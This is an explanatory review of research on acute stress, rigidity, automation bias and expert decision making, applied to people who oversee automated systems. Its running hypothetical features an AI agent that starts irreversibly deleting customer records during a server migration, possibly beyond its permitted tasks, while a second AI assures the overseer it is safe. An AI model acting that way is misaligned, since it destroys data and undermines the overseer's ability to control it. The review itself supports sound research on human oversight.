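# AI decision support and rigidity in stressed human overseers

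## What does it mean for a stressed overseer to be rigid?

An overseer monitors an automated system and can approve, stop or correct what it does. Overseers often work under time pressure, tired, or afraid of the consequences of a mistake. Psychologists have long suspected that people in that state become rigid, meaning that they fail to change an assessment or an action when the evidence calls for it. Decision support is software that gathers evidence, assesses a situation or recommends an action while a person makes the decision. Pilots, doctors and nuclear plant operators have used it for decades, and people who supervise AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little human direction) now use it too. Researchers have not settled whether decision support reduces rigidity or makes it worse. They have mostly studied stress and machine advice separately, and few experiments combine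 a stressed person, a machine's advice and a system to supervise.

In a hypothetical case, an overseer late in a night shift is watching an AI agent move a company's customer records to new servers. An alarm shows that the agent has started deleting records and that the deletions will become permanent in two minutes. Next to the alarm, a second AI system displays its assessment that the agent is removing duplicates and can safely continue. The overseer could open the agent's activity log, compare the number of records on the old and new servers, or read the list of tasks the agent is allowed to do. The overseer can then let the agent run, pause it, shut down the whole customer service (locking thousands of people out until morning), or call a manager.

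### Four kinds of rigid behaviour

The overseer might look at fewer sources, reading the alarm and the assessment but never opening the record count, even though that would take ten seconds. In a 2015 review of aircrew research for NASA, Dismukes, Goldsmith and Kochan report that people under stress consider fewer alternatives and process information less fully. They explain that when people are anxious, their goals guide their attention less, and loud or threatening signals capture it more easily. An overseer who keeps looking back at a flashing alarm has also stopped gathering evidence.

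Or the overseer might repeat a practised response. If the right answer in fifty training drills was to pause the agent, then pausing is the dominant response, the one practised most and given most readily. Laboratory researchers often look for this in perseverative errors, which *Perceived chronic stress influences the effect of acute stress on cognitive flexibility* defines as repeated use of a rule or strategy that no longer helps. In *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control*, Zwosta, Karcz and colleagues (2025) trained people to press a particular key for each of eight pictures, 98 times per picture, to win money or avoid losing it. Then they removed the money and asked people to press whichever key would produce a given colour. Sometimes this was not the trained key, and the researchers measured the strength of the habit by the extra errors or hesitation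 on those trials. Among 129 people, about half of whom had first gone through a stressful procedure, they found no evidence that stress strengthened the habit. The experiment did not involve machine advice or oversight.

Sticking to a first assessment is another kind of rigidity, one that concerns what the overseer believes. Suppose the overseer reasonably concludes that an agent is deleting duplicates, but the log then shows it deleting records that have no copy. *Behind Human Error* (1994) calls it fixation if the overseer keeps believing in duplicates over time despite opportunities to revise, meaning cues the overseer saw or could have seen. The first assessment usually fits the partial evidence available at the time. The trouble comes later, when the person misses, discounts or explains away contrary evidence.

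Finally, the overseer might pass control upward, by ringing the manager and waiting while the two minutes run out. Driskell and Salas (1991), in *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, tested whether stress concentrates decisions at the top of a small group. They showed 78 US Navy students pairs of checkerboard patterns and asked which contained more white. Each student chose, saw the choice of a partner of higher or lower rank, and chose again. In half the conditions, they added stress by threatening to release tear gas and telling the student that only their own score would count for the team. When the two disagreed, students paired with a superior kept their own choice 57% of the time without stress and 41% with it. Students paired with a subordinate also gave way more under stress, keeping their choice 60% of the time instead of 73%. Stress made both ranks more open to the other person,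 which doesn't fit well with the idea that control moves upward.

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton's 1981 threat-rigidity theory links several of these behaviours. In the theory, as Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* summarises it, threat restricts information and concentrates control, which pushes people towards the dominant response. The findings on the navy students give reason not to assume that the behaviours occur together, so an experiment that finds one of them does not establish the others.

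### Rigid and wrong are different things

A practised response is often right. Airline pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators, and the NASA review describes them as fairly reliable when a real engine fails, partly because they can rely on recognition and recall instead of slow deliberation. The review raises more concern about the decisions that follow an engine fire, which depend on fuel, weather and position and can't be fully rehearsed. Sutcliffe and Vogus (2003) point out that "threat rigidity" has taken on a negative meaning its originators never intended, since they thought the tendency could be functional.

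People can also do badly without being rigid. In one of Laycock's thesis experiments, participants under threat learned more slowly and scored lower than others, but they were less likely to stick with a choice and pursued short-term rewards instead. An overseer might likewise lose the records by repeatedly pausing and restarting the agent, and advice to "stay flexible" would not help.

The definition of rigidity depends heavily on the words "when the evidence calls for it", which are hard to apply after an accident. *Behind Human Error* warns that some discrepant signals are false alarms that a good diagnostician should discount, and that hindsight makes the important cue look obvious. An experimenter can avoid this problem by deciding beforehand which piece of evidence should change a participant's mind, but an accident investigator usually can't.

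Rigidity can lead an overseer either to hold back or to escalate, which means moving to a stronger or less reversible action. Shutting down the whole customer service would be rigid if the overseer did it from drill when the log already showed harmless duplicates. *Decision Making Within and Outside Standard Operating Procedures*, a study of firefighters, notes that guidance lets them depart from standard procedure when lives are at risk in unprecedented conditions, but that those same conditions may create the stress that pushes people back towards the procedure.

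Doing nothing can also be rigid. The Flight Safety Foundation describes airline pilots who were surprised by a critical situation and failed to react in time, and it links such cases to freezing and denial. *Behind Human Error* describes patterns of fixation that differ in outward behaviour. In "this and nothing else", people repeat one action or recheck one channel despite getting no result. In "everything is O.K.", they leave things alone while warnings accumulate. In "everything but that", they jump between explanations, which looks like the opposite of fixation, but never consider the correct one.

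Counting interventions is a bad way to measure rigidity, because an overseer who pauses the agent at every alarm may be as insensitive to evidence as one who never pauses it. To measure rigidity, an experimenter has to vary the evidence while keeping the alarm the same, and see whether the overseer's action changes with the evidence.

### Stress, deadlines, workload and fatigue

Acute stress is a short-term bodily and mental reaction to a demand or threat. *Stress, Cognition, and Human Performance* (Staal, 2004) adopts a definition in which stress depends on how large a person perceives the demand to be, whether they think they can cope, and how much coping matters to them. The NASA review uses a narrower definition, in which stress begins when a person feels threatened and doubts their ability to handle the situation. A demanding situation that the person feels able to manage is a challenge,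 and may improve performance. Under either definition, the same alarm can stress one overseer and not another.

Time pressure, by contrast, is partly a matter of arithmetic. Staal reports a formula from Hendy, Farrell and East in which decision time is the amount of information to process divided by the rate of processing, and time pressure is decision time divided by the time available. If the overseer has six screens of evidence to read and can read two a minute, the decision needs three minutes. If only two minutes are available, time pressure is 1.5, and the overseer will leave something unread, however calm they are.

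Staal distinguishes task load, the demand a task imposes, from workload, the demand the person experiences. Prior experience can make the same task load feel lighter. Fatigue is the reduced capacity that follows long effort or lost sleep, and a tired overseer may face no alarm or deadline.

Writers often fail to distinguish stress from fatigue, workload and time pressure. A table by Rash and Manning for the Flight Safety Foundation (2009) lists fear, mental fatigue, sleep deprivation and high workload alike as "stressors". In experiments, a deadline reduces the time people have and may also make them anxious, and Staal finds that researchers rarely separate these effects. Separating them is even harder in real emergencies. Dismukes and his co-authors identified 212 crew errors in twelve airline accidents, but their study design did not allow them to separate the effects of stress from those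 of workload, time pressure or unfamiliar circumstances.

The remedy depends on the cause of the rigidity. An overseer who skips the record count for lack of time needs more time or fewer screens. An extra minute may not help one who opens it but cannot hold the figures in mind because worry is occupying working memory. The kind of threat may matter too. DeBode and Mazzei (2025) reviewed the threat-rigidity literature in *Old Habits Die Hard* and still asked researchers to clarify which threats produce rigid responses.

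### Anchoring, automation bias and the weight of advice

Anchoring happens when a figure or assessment someone has already seen pulls their later judgment toward it. Automation bias is using a machine's output instead of searching for evidence oneself. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses the term more broadly, for any tendency to over-rely on an automated system, but the narrower sense is more useful here because it separates automation bias from anchoring. The overseer could open every log, and so show no automation bias, but still end up too close to the machine's figure through anchoring.

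Skitka's *Automation*, a report on experiments for NASA, defines two kinds of error that can result from automation bias. A commission error is following wrong machine advice without checking it, or despite contrary evidence. The overseer makes one by letting the agent run when the record count shows that customers are disappearing. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when the agent deletes records, no alarm appears and the overseer never looks. Alberdi (2009) cautions that failures to react in the absence of an alarm have several causes, and that the label "over-reliance" can lead to the wrong remedy. For example, more training in scepticism will do little to help an overseer who missed the problem because they were busy with another agent.

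For numerical judgments, researchers have a measure of how far advice moves people. A participant makes a first estimate, sees the advice and makes a final estimate. Then

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

Suppose an overseer first puts the chance that the agent is malfunctioning at 20%, sees the machine's figure of 50%, and settles on 35%. The weight of advice is (35 − 20) ÷ (50 − 20), or 0.5, because the overseer moved halfway to the machine's figure. A value of 0 means no movement and 1 means complete adoption. A final estimate of 14% would give −0.2, a move away from the advice. If the first estimate already equals the advice, the formula divides by zero, so cases of initial agreement, which may be very common with a good machine, drop out of the data. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, add that researchers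 often clip values outside the range from 0 to 1, which can hide extreme reactions.

Giving advice a high weight can be correct. If two estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the best weight on the advice is the person's error variance (the average squared error) divided by the sum of both variances. If both are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. If the machine's typical error is half the person's, its variance is a quarter as large, and the best weight is 1 ÷ 1.25, or 0.8. People usually give advice much less weight than they should. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, put the usual average at 0.2 to 0.3, which suggests that most people rely too much on their own first estimate. The weak point in the calculation is the assumption of independence. If the machine's assessment is based on the same alarm the overseer has just read, agreement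 between them adds little evidence.

Averages can also mislead. Himmelstein and Budescu model advice-taking as a choice between declining, adopting and compromising. An average weight of 0.5 on the machine's advice could therefore describe two groups that are very different for an overseer's employer: one where everyone weights the advice and their own judgment equally, and one where half copy the machine and half ignore it.

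The weight of advice is evidence of rigidity only if the advice is wrong and the person could have found that out, or if the person keeps the same estimate after new evidence arrives. This is hard to test in the invented case because the alarm and the machine's assessment appear together, so the overseer never forms a first estimate without the machine. The overseer starts from the machine's assessment, and sticking to it looks the same as following advice.

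### Two rival predictions

One prediction is that decision support makes stressed overseers more flexible. If anxiety takes up attention and working memory, a display that keeps the relevant facts in view frees some of that capacity. It may also cut the reading from six screens to three, so that the overseer needs only ninety seconds of the two minutes and has thirty left to check the record count.

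The other prediction is that accepting the machine's answer becomes the new dominant response. An overseer who has accepted a thousand correct assessments has practised accepting more than anything else. If stress pushes people towards what they have practised, this overseer will accept the machine's answer without using the thirty seconds.

Average accuracy cannot show whether decision support frees a stressed overseer's attention or makes the machine's answer the dominant response, because a machine that is usually right will raise the average either way. The informative cases are those in which the machine is wrong, or was right until the evidence changed, and the overseer has an independent way to tell. If support frees attention, stressed people with the aid should open at least as many independent sources as stressed people without it, and revise as promptly when contrary evidence appears.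 If the machine's answer has become dominant, stress should make people with the aid check less and follow more wrong advice, and long practice with a reliable aid should strengthen the effect.

Skitka ran part of this test, without the stress. Eighty students kept a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map for 100 events that needed a response. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. Skitka told them that the aid could make mistakes but the instruments were always accurate. On the 88 events where the aid worked properly, the aided students averaged about 11 more correct responses than the unaided students. Over all 100 events, they averaged 5 more. The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six events the aid failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for the unaided students, and followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions.

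Blind trust in the aid probably doesn't explain this result, since the students underestimated its reliability. The result also gives some reason to doubt that support frees attention, because the aided students tracked the target no better and found the session no easier. However, they were undergraduates using a simple aid, and they were not under threat.

Evidence from people under pressure is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues gave 28 pathology experts AI estimates, sometimes with a deadline, and found that the AI reduced the accuracy lost to time pressure but that the experts also relied on it more. This partly supports both predictions, but the study did not measure stress, and the experts had no system to supervise. Driskell and Salas found that stressed navy students yielded more readily to a partner's answer. The partner was a person, and the patterns the students judged had no correct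 answer, so the experiment could not show whether they would have yielded as readily to a machine that was plainly wrong.

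## Does threat make people rigid?

The worry that a stressed overseer will accept a machine's answer by reflex rests on a more general claim that threat pushes people towards what they have practised most. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton made this claim in 1981, and management researchers still cite it widely. Psychologists have tested parts of it in the laboratory, often by making volunteers give a speech to unresponsive judges or hold a hand in ice water. The volunteers had no system to supervise and received no advice from a machine, so the results bear on how a stressed overseer thinks, but not on how a display would change that thinking.

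### From threat to outcome

The sequence starts with a threat to the vital interests of a person, group or organisation, which leads to two changes. Less information gets through, because attention narrows and people rely on fewer channels. Control also tightens, as influence moves up the hierarchy to fewer people. Both changes favour the dominant response, since little new information arrives that might contradict it and few people are in a position to object.

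Whether rigidity helps depends on the threat. As Psych Safety explains, Staw and his co-authors expected it to help when conditions had changed only a little, because a response that worked before would probably work again. They expected it to do harm when conditions had changed radically and earlier learning no longer applied. An overseer who has paused fifty runaway agents in training can safely pause the fifty-first if it fails in the same way. But if pausing this agent would leave the customer records half moved and unreadable, pausing makes things worse. Staw and his co-authors called the effect two-edged because it raises both an organisation's chance of surviving and its chance of collapse.

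Staw and his co-authors reviewed older studies and collected no new data. They argued that the same sequence appears at three levels, drawing on experiments on stress for individuals, research on cohesion and conformity for groups, and studies of crisis and retrenchment for organisations.

The theory predicts that threat makes groups rigid only under certain conditions. If members blame an outside source for the threat and think they can win, they pull together, back their leader and ignore unusual solutions. If they blame their own failings or expect to lose, cohesion falls, the leader's position weakens and members start to dissent. An operations team might therefore unite against an intruder, but start arguing if an AI agent it had set up badly began deleting records.

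Staw and colleagues also questioned Irving Janis's theory of groupthink, which holds that a group's cohesion leads it into bad decisions. All of Janis's cases involved an external threat, so the threat may have been the initial cause of the bad decisions. Staw and his co-authors cited an experiment in which making a group more cohesive did not harm its decisions in the way Janis predicted.

The weakest part of the argument is the parallel between levels. The authors admitted that their sources used overlapping but different ideas of threat and control. A committee that stops listening to its junior members and a pilot who stops looking at a dial are both "restricting information", but they may have little else in common. Psych Safety considers the parallel well argued but undemonstrated.

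The evidence on individuals was also old, mostly from the 1940s and 1950s, and experiments of that era could be crude. *Complex Decision-Making Under Threat*, a University of York doctoral thesis (Laycock, 2025), describes one published in 1962. Researchers convinced people on an aircraft that it was about to crash, gave them paperwork and later counted the errors. The errors are evidence that fear hurts performance, but they don't show that frightened people return to practised responses, as the theory requires.

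Later work has done little to fill the gap. DeBode, Mazzei and two colleagues reviewed four decades of research for the *Journal of Management* in 2025. They found that the theory had become popular in many fields, but researchers had strayed from its assumptions and core arguments and had barely developed it. Its many citations are therefore poor evidence that it is true. The reviewers called for studies of the conditions under which the theory holds, and for methods that could follow its effects across levels and over time.

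### Do threatened people take in less information?

Some experiments find the narrowing the theory describes. In one by Wichary and colleagues (2016), which Laycock summarises, participants had to choose the most productive of four job candidates and could open as much information about each as they wanted. Those who had first looked at distressing pictures opened less information, concentrated on the items that mattered most and used simpler rules to choose. This kind of narrowing need not lead to a worse choice, because reading the most important items first is a reasonable way to save effort.

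Other people under threat look for more information. Laycock also cites Frey and colleagues (2014), who tested people in hospital waiting rooms before surgery and found that those in a threatened state sampled more information before deciding. One explanation is that uncertainty is unpleasant and an anxious person searches to reduce it. An overseer who opens log after log while the deadline passes would fit this pattern better than the one in the 1981 paper.

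Threat may also change how much evidence people need, depending on the conclusion. *Under Threat, Weaker Evidence Is Required to Reach Undesirable Conclusions* (2021) reports that people who feel threatened settle on a bad interpretation with less evidence than they would otherwise need. Its example is someone who hears a pop in a dark alley, which could be a gunshot or a champagne cork. Wrongly assuming it was a gunshot does little harm. A frightened overseer might similarly be quick to decide that an agent is malfunctioning, which would lead to unnecessary shutdowns. This would count as rigidity only if the overseer kept to the conclusion after seeing contradictory evidence in the log.

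Threat has a similar effect on when soldiers decide. In *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty* (2024), military personnel decided whether to shoot at simulated targets, sometimes under threat of an electric shock. The threat made them respond sooner and with less confidence, but they were no worse at telling friend from foe. When the targets were hard to see, by contrast, they were more inclined to shoot, so they hit more enemies and more friends.

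The evidence on this first step is therefore mixed. Threat can narrow or widen a person's search, and people who decide sooner may not make worse decisions.

### Working memory and switching

People also have to use the information they take in, which requires abilities that psychologists call executive functions. These include working memory (holding and manipulating information for a few seconds), cognitive flexibility (switching between tasks or rules) and inhibition (holding back a response or ignoring a distraction). In a 2016 meta-analysis of experiments on acute stress and executive functions, Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas concluded that stress impaired working memory and cognitive flexibility. Its effects on inhibition were mixed, with stressed people worse at ignoring distractions but better at stopping a response they were about to make.

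The improvement in stopping under stress is hard to reconcile with threat-rigidity theory, which predicts that threat makes people fall back on their dominant response. If stress makes people better at stopping, it should help them resist that response. For example, it should help an overseer who has drilled "pause" fifty times to hold back when pausing would corrupt the records.

It is not clear that stress helps people stop a response. Dang (2017) argued in *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, a commentary on the meta-analysis, that it had put several tasks in the wrong category. In the most important of these, people press a key for each item in a series but must hold back when one particular item appears. The meta-analysis counted this as a test of attention. When Dang moved it to the tests of stopping, which it resembles, the estimated benefit of stress fell to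 0.06 of the typical spread between people's scores. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.17 to 0.29, so the data were compatible with modest harm as well as modest benefit. Results from individual studies ranged from −0.75 to 0.61.

In *Response*, Shields (2017) defended the original categories. People's scores on the disputed task correlate with their scores on attention tests but not on classic stopping tests. Stress also lowered performance on the task by 0.29, close to the 0.18 for other attention tests, whereas it raised performance on stopping tests by 0.295. The first argument is stronger. The second is partly circular, because Shields sorts tasks by how stress affects them in order to show that stress affects the categories differently. Shields agreed with Dang that the effect of stress on inhibition was still undecided, because the studies were few and varied.

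Neither of them questioned the findings on working memory and flexibility, but Dang added that stress had no detectable effect across five of the studies, which had asked people only to repeat a list in order (−0.06, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.17). Dang suggested that stress leaves short-term storage alone and interferes with manipulating what is stored. If so, a stressed overseer might remember that the old server held 40,000 records but struggle to compare that figure with the new server's count while reading a log.

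The result for flexibility has exceptions too. Morava, Tari and colleagues (2023), in *Acute stress imparts a transient benefit to task-switching*, asked 40 young adults to look towards a target or away from it, switching task after every second trial. People are usually slower to look towards a target just after looking away from one. The researchers expected stress to increase this delay, but it disappeared right after the participants gave a speech and did arithmetic in front of judges. It returned after they exercised or rested for 20 minutes. The study had no unstressed comparison group, so stress may not have removed the delay, although practice alone would not easily explain why it returned.

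The flexibility tested in laboratories also differs from the kind an overseer needs. Morava's participants knew both tasks and knew when to switch, whereas an overseer has to notice that a switch is due. Reversal learning comes closer, because the experimenter changes which choice is rewarded without announcing it. In a 2020 experiment by Paret and Bublatzky, which Laycock describes, people picked between two options while the background colour told them whether they might receive a small electric shock. After a reversal, they chose the wrong option more often when a shock was possible. This is rigidity in the strict sense, because people were late to act on changed evidence.

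### Do stressed people fall back on habits?

Being slow to abandon an option that was rewarded a minute ago is different from returning to a response practised many times, and the theory depends on the second. The best-known evidence that people return to practised responses under stress comes from two experiments by Schwabe and Wolf, published in 2009 and 2010. Smeets, Ashton and colleagues describe the method in *Does stress consistently favor habits over goal-directed behaviors?* (2023). Participants learned that clicking one symbol often delivered a sip of chocolate milk and that clicking another often delivered orange juice. They then ate chocolate pudding or oranges until they were full, which should have made one of the drinks less appealing. Finally, they chose between the symbols again, this time without receiving either drink.

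A person pursuing a goal should now click less for the drink they are sick of, while a person acting from habit should click as much as before. Unstressed participants clicked less, but those who had held a hand in ice water while an experimenter watched and filmed them kept clicking as before. Stress had this effect both when it came before the learning, in the 2009 experiment, and when it came after the meal, in the 2010 experiment.

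Smeets and colleagues repeated both experiments with larger groups, analysing 80 people in the first and 95 in the second. They published their plans beforehand and obtained the original materials from Schwabe. The ice water did raise blood pressure and cortisol, a stress hormone, but stressed and unstressed participants made similar choices.

The unstressed participants had not behaved as expected either. They showed no preference between the drink they should still have wanted and the one they should have been sick of. In the first experiment, the meal had put people off both drinks to a similar degree. Without goal-directed behaviour in the control group, the researchers could not test whether stress replaces it with habit, so their results do not refute the original finding. The replications do show that the original procedure is fragile. It is also selective, because only 20–25% of volunteers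 met the entry requirements, which included liking all the foods.

Smeets and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in the design. Behaviour counts as habitual if the meal doesn't change it, but the meal may have no effect for other reasons. For example, the person may not be paying attention, or may still quite like chocolate milk.

Zwosta and colleagues avoided this problem by having the trained key conflict with the key that the goal required. Their training did create habits, but stress did not strengthen them in either of two experiments. One experiment stressed participants with a mock job interview in front of a jury, and the other had them do mental arithmetic on camera with a foot in ice water. The researchers calculated that the data were about five times more probable if stress made no difference to habits than if it did. This is moderate evidence that stress had no effect, which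 is more than a failure to find an effect usually provides.

Earlier studies found that stress shifted people towards habit only if they had a strong cortisol response, high chronic stress or low working memory capacity. Zwosta and colleagues found no shift among the 51 stressed participants whose cortisol had clearly risen, and no link with chronic stress. They did not measure working memory, so it may still matter. They also suggest that stress might make people fall back on habit when something else is already straining their ability to pursue goals. An overseer following several agents at once could be in that position.

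The training also took only one session, whereas a pilot or firefighter may rehearse a procedure for years. The experiment is good evidence against a general shift to habit after a few minutes of stress, but much weaker evidence about responses as deeply learned as an experienced operator's.

### Changing course too often

Stress also produces some behaviour that is close to the opposite of rigid. In *The effects of threat on complex decision-making*, Laycock, Schofield and McCall (2024) built a virtual office block from which 100 participants had to escape through a series of rooms, each with four doors. Every door moved them further from a danger zone, but sometimes also moved them back towards it. Two doors offered larger gains but lost more ground over time, which participants had to learn from experience. Half of the participants went down in a lift past fires and breaking glass and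 heard that the building was collapsing. The other half saw an ordinary office.

Each person made 100 choices, and the researchers subtracted the number of bad doors from the number of good ones. The average score was −13 under threat and −1 without it, or roughly 43 good choices compared with 50. Participants in the ordinary office had clearly improved by their second set of 20 choices, while those in the collapsing building took until the fourth.

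The threatened participants switched doors more than the others did, whereas a rigid person would do badly by sticking with a poor door. The researchers fitted a mathematical model of learning to the choices and found that gains influenced the threatened group more (0.28 against 0.08, on a scale from 0 to 1). This group was also less inclined to repeat a choice, although the evidence only just excluded a difference of zero. Threatened people seem to have moved to whichever door had most recently given a good result.

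In the second study of the thesis, 100 people escaped from both a threatening building and a calm one. Each room had three doors. One opened 70% of the time and the other two 30%, and the best door changed after every 30 choices. Laycock expected threat to lower scores and make people less responsive to feedback. Participants opened an average of 53.7 doors out of 120 under threat and 54.2 without it, a difference well within what chance could produce.

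These scores offer little reassurance because both groups performed close to chance, which left little room for threat to make them worse. A person choosing at random would open 52 doors on average, and one who always knew the best door would open 84.

The more informative result concerns how people learned. In the model that Laycock used, a person updates their expectation of a door after each attempt:

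new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × (outcome − old expectation),

where the outcome is 1 if the door opens and 0 if it is locked. The average learning rate was 0.59 under threat and 0.51 without it. Suppose someone has correctly learned that the best door opens 70% of the time, and then finds it locked by bad luck. At a rate of 0.51 their expectation falls from 0.70 to 0.34. At 0.59 it falls to 0.29, just below the 0.30 that the bad doors deserve, and the person has a reason to leave the best door after a single failure. If the best door really has changed, the faster drop is an advantage.

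Threatened participants were also estimated to pick the door they currently rated highest somewhat more consistently. They revised their opinions quickly and acted on them. This would suit a fast-changing emergency in which each signal is reliable, but not one with noisy signals.

Threat delayed people's response to a reversal in Paret and Bublatzky's experiment but sped up learning in Laycock's. A plausible explanation, which Laycock points out, is that an electric shock unrelated to the task is a distraction, whereas people's choices in the collapsing building determined how close the danger was. An alarm about the agent's deletions is a threat that the overseer can act on, while the fear of losing a job over the deletions is closer to the shock. However, the two experiments also differed in other ways, and Laycock and colleagues call for a direct comparison.

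Timing may matter as well. Many experimenters end the stressful procedure before the main task begins. Zwosta's participants waited ten minutes before training, and Smeets and colleagues left a gap of 20 minutes in the drinks experiments. Cortisol is still high at that point, but the person is no longer in danger and may be recovering, whereas an overseer with two minutes left is still under threat.

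The task also affects the result. Laycock compares two experiments on choices with uncertain payoffs. In a card game run by Simonovic and colleagues (2017), decks that looked good at first turned out to be bad, so participants had to change their minds. People who expected to give a speech chose less often than others from the decks that paid best over time. In an experiment by Byrne and colleagues (2020), the less predictable option always paid more in the long run, so a simple rule was enough. People who had been through the ice-water procedure made better choices there than unstressed people. This contrast fits the 1981 paper's distinction between situations in which old learning still works and those in which it no longer does, although the experimenters were not testing that distinction.

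### When the clock runs out

Stress may do the most harm when combined with a deadline. In *Acute stress impairs decision-making at varying levels of decision complexity*, Doroc, Yadav and Murawski (2025) gave 42 people, mostly students, puzzles with objectively correct answers. Each puzzle showed eight items with weights and prices, a weight limit and a target value. Participants had up to 40 seconds to work out whether any combination of items reached the target without exceeding the limit. Each person attempted 72 puzzles after a stressful speech and arithmetic test, and another 72 on a different day after a harmless version of that test.

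The main analysis covered the 27 participants whose cortisol clearly rose. They answered about 80% of the puzzles correctly. For each standard deviation increase in cortisol, their accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points and their chance of using the full 40 seconds rose by the same amount. Most of this drop in accuracy came on puzzles where time ran out. Accuracy on those fell by 4.5 points per standard deviation, compared with 0.7 points on the others, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

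When time ran out, people with higher cortisol were also more likely to answer "no", and stress did the most harm on puzzles where the correct answer was "yes". To answer "yes" with confidence, a person has to find a combination that works. Someone still searching at 40 seconds has not found one, so "no" is a natural default. Nobody had trained participants to answer "no", and failing to find a combination is some evidence that there isn't one, so the answer need not be a dominant response. A stressed person who searched less effectively would make the same errors without being rigid.

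Doroc and colleagues noticed the role of time only after looking at the data, and they had not preregistered the study. The 40-second limit was the same on both days, so they did not vary time pressure independently. Running out of time may also partly reflect how difficult a person found a puzzle. Their result is a good reason to run an experiment that varies stress and deadlines separately, but it is weaker support for a firm conclusion about how the two combine.

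Stress can also change which option people prefer when the outcomes are uncertain. *Effects of stress on decisions under uncertainty* (Starcke and Brand, 2016) pooled 32 studies and found that stress made people take more risks or pursue larger rewards in tasks where doing so was a disadvantage. The standardised difference was 0.26. If scores follow a bell curve, this means about 60% of stressed people would take more risk than the average unstressed person, compared with 50% if stress had no effect. In other tasks the difference was 0.01, so stress does not seem to make people take more risks in general. It may weaken their ability to learn that an attractive option is a bad one, as also happened at the doors of the collapsing building.

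### How much of the theory holds for one person?

The theory's claim about limited mental capacity holds up best. Acute stress tends to make it harder to manipulate information in working memory and to switch between tasks, although the effects vary and a few experiments find improvement. Attention sometimes narrows as the theory describes, but people under threat may also search more widely. Tightened control has no clear equivalent in a person working alone, so these experiments don't test that part of the theory.

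The central claim, that threat drives individuals back to their dominant response, has weak support. The original habit experiments have not replicated, the replications could not test the question properly, and the stronger design found no such effect. The claim may still hold for procedures that people have rehearsed for years, or for people whose working memory is already full, but those cases would need direct tests. Researchers would also need to compare familiar and new threats at the same level of stress, because the 1981 paper's prediction about when rigidity helps depends on which kind of threat people face.

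This makes "stress causes rigidity" too simple a basis for designing decision support or training overseers. The person watching the customer records might be slow to notice that the agent's behaviour has changed, or might reverse a good decision because of one misleading signal. Requiring a stressed overseer to reconsider would help with the first problem but could make the second worse.

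## How do experienced people decide under pressure?

Most volunteers in the stress experiments were doing a task they had learned that day. An overseer may have years of practice, which could change how stress affects their decisions. Researchers in naturalistic decision making study experienced people in the conditions of their work. *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993) describes settings where the situation keeps changing, people have to react as it changes, the goals are poorly defined, and the people know the work. The studies cover decisions made under time pressure and often in real danger. However, the firefighters in these studies received no advice from an AI and had no automated system to supervise.

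### The fireground study

*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988), the best-known study in the field, examined how fire commanders make decisions under severe time pressure. The researchers interviewed 26 officers, who had an average of 23 years' experience, about 32 difficult incidents. Each officer first told the story from beginning to end. The interviewers then built a timeline and asked, at each decision point, what the officer had noticed, which options had come to mind and why the officer had picked one. They covered 156 decision points and estimated that the officers had settled about 78% of them in less than a minute.

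At 127 of the 156 points, the officers recognised the situation as a kind they knew and did what usually works. At 11 others, they faced something unfamiliar and had to invent a course of action. They compared options at just 18, or under 12%. The researchers had expected officers who were short of time to compare only two options, which they considered a radical idea. Most of the officers did not think they had made a decision.

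A fire at an oil pumping station was the exception. A tank ruptured and caught fire in midwinter, and the local chiefs had never seen anything like it. They compared options at 8 of the 22 decision points, whereas officers did so at only 10 of the 134 in all the other incidents. Some of the discussions lasted hours. The fire burned for a week, and the chiefs contained it largely because they brought in consultants who had fought fires of that size and could see immediately what to do.

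### Cues, expectations and a mental test

Klein and his co-authors used the interviews to build a model of the recognition-primed decision, in which an expert recognises a situation as typical and tests the first workable action instead of comparing options. In *Making Decisions in Natural Environments*, Klein (1997) describes how the person notices cues, such as the colour of smoke, and matches them to a familiar type of situation. Once they make the match, they know which cues matter, which goals are realistic, what should happen next and what people normally do. In the simplest cases, they then act straight away.

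If the action might not work, the person imagines carrying it out. They go ahead if they foresee no problem, change the plan if they foresee one they can fix, and otherwise move on to the next most typical action. One commander in the fireground study had to rescue a semi-conscious woman who was hanging face down from the supports of a road sign. He thought of the standard harness, but it fastens from the front, and he saw that turning her over would endanger her and his crew. He rejected a second kind of strap for the same reason, and could not think of a new way to use it that was simple enough to explain to his crew. Then he remembered the belts firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which can fasten from behind. He decided in less than a minute and never compared two options.

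His choice was a poor one because the belt was made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat. The woman slipped through it, and luckily a crew on a ladder below caught her. The commander realised only afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists. Testing one action at a time is fast, but people can test only the options they think of.

Expectations matter because they let a person discover that the first match was wrong. At a plastics factory, a commander aimed his hoses at what looked like the source of the smoke. He expected the smoke to turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds if the water was reaching the fire. It did not, so he concluded that the fire was burning further inside. Klein explains that when an expectation fails like this, the person reassesses the situation. They may try to build a story that accounts for all the cues, or build several and judge which is most plausible.

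The method also depends on the first idea usually being good. Klein describes a test in which 16 skilled chess players thought aloud about four positions. Grandmasters had approved only 20 of the 124 legal moves in those positions (16%). Of the 64 moves that the players mentioned first, 41 were approved moves (64%). The players' first ideas were therefore much better than chance, but more than a third of them still should have been rejected. The players were not in danger, so the test does not show how good first ideas are under stress.

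### Fast recognition can look like rigidity

A fire commander who considers one familiar action and carries it out within seconds looks much like the frightened person in threat-rigidity theory. But stopping to list alternatives would give the fire time to grow. An observer could not tell skill from rigidity until the evidence changed and the commander either changed plans or didn't.

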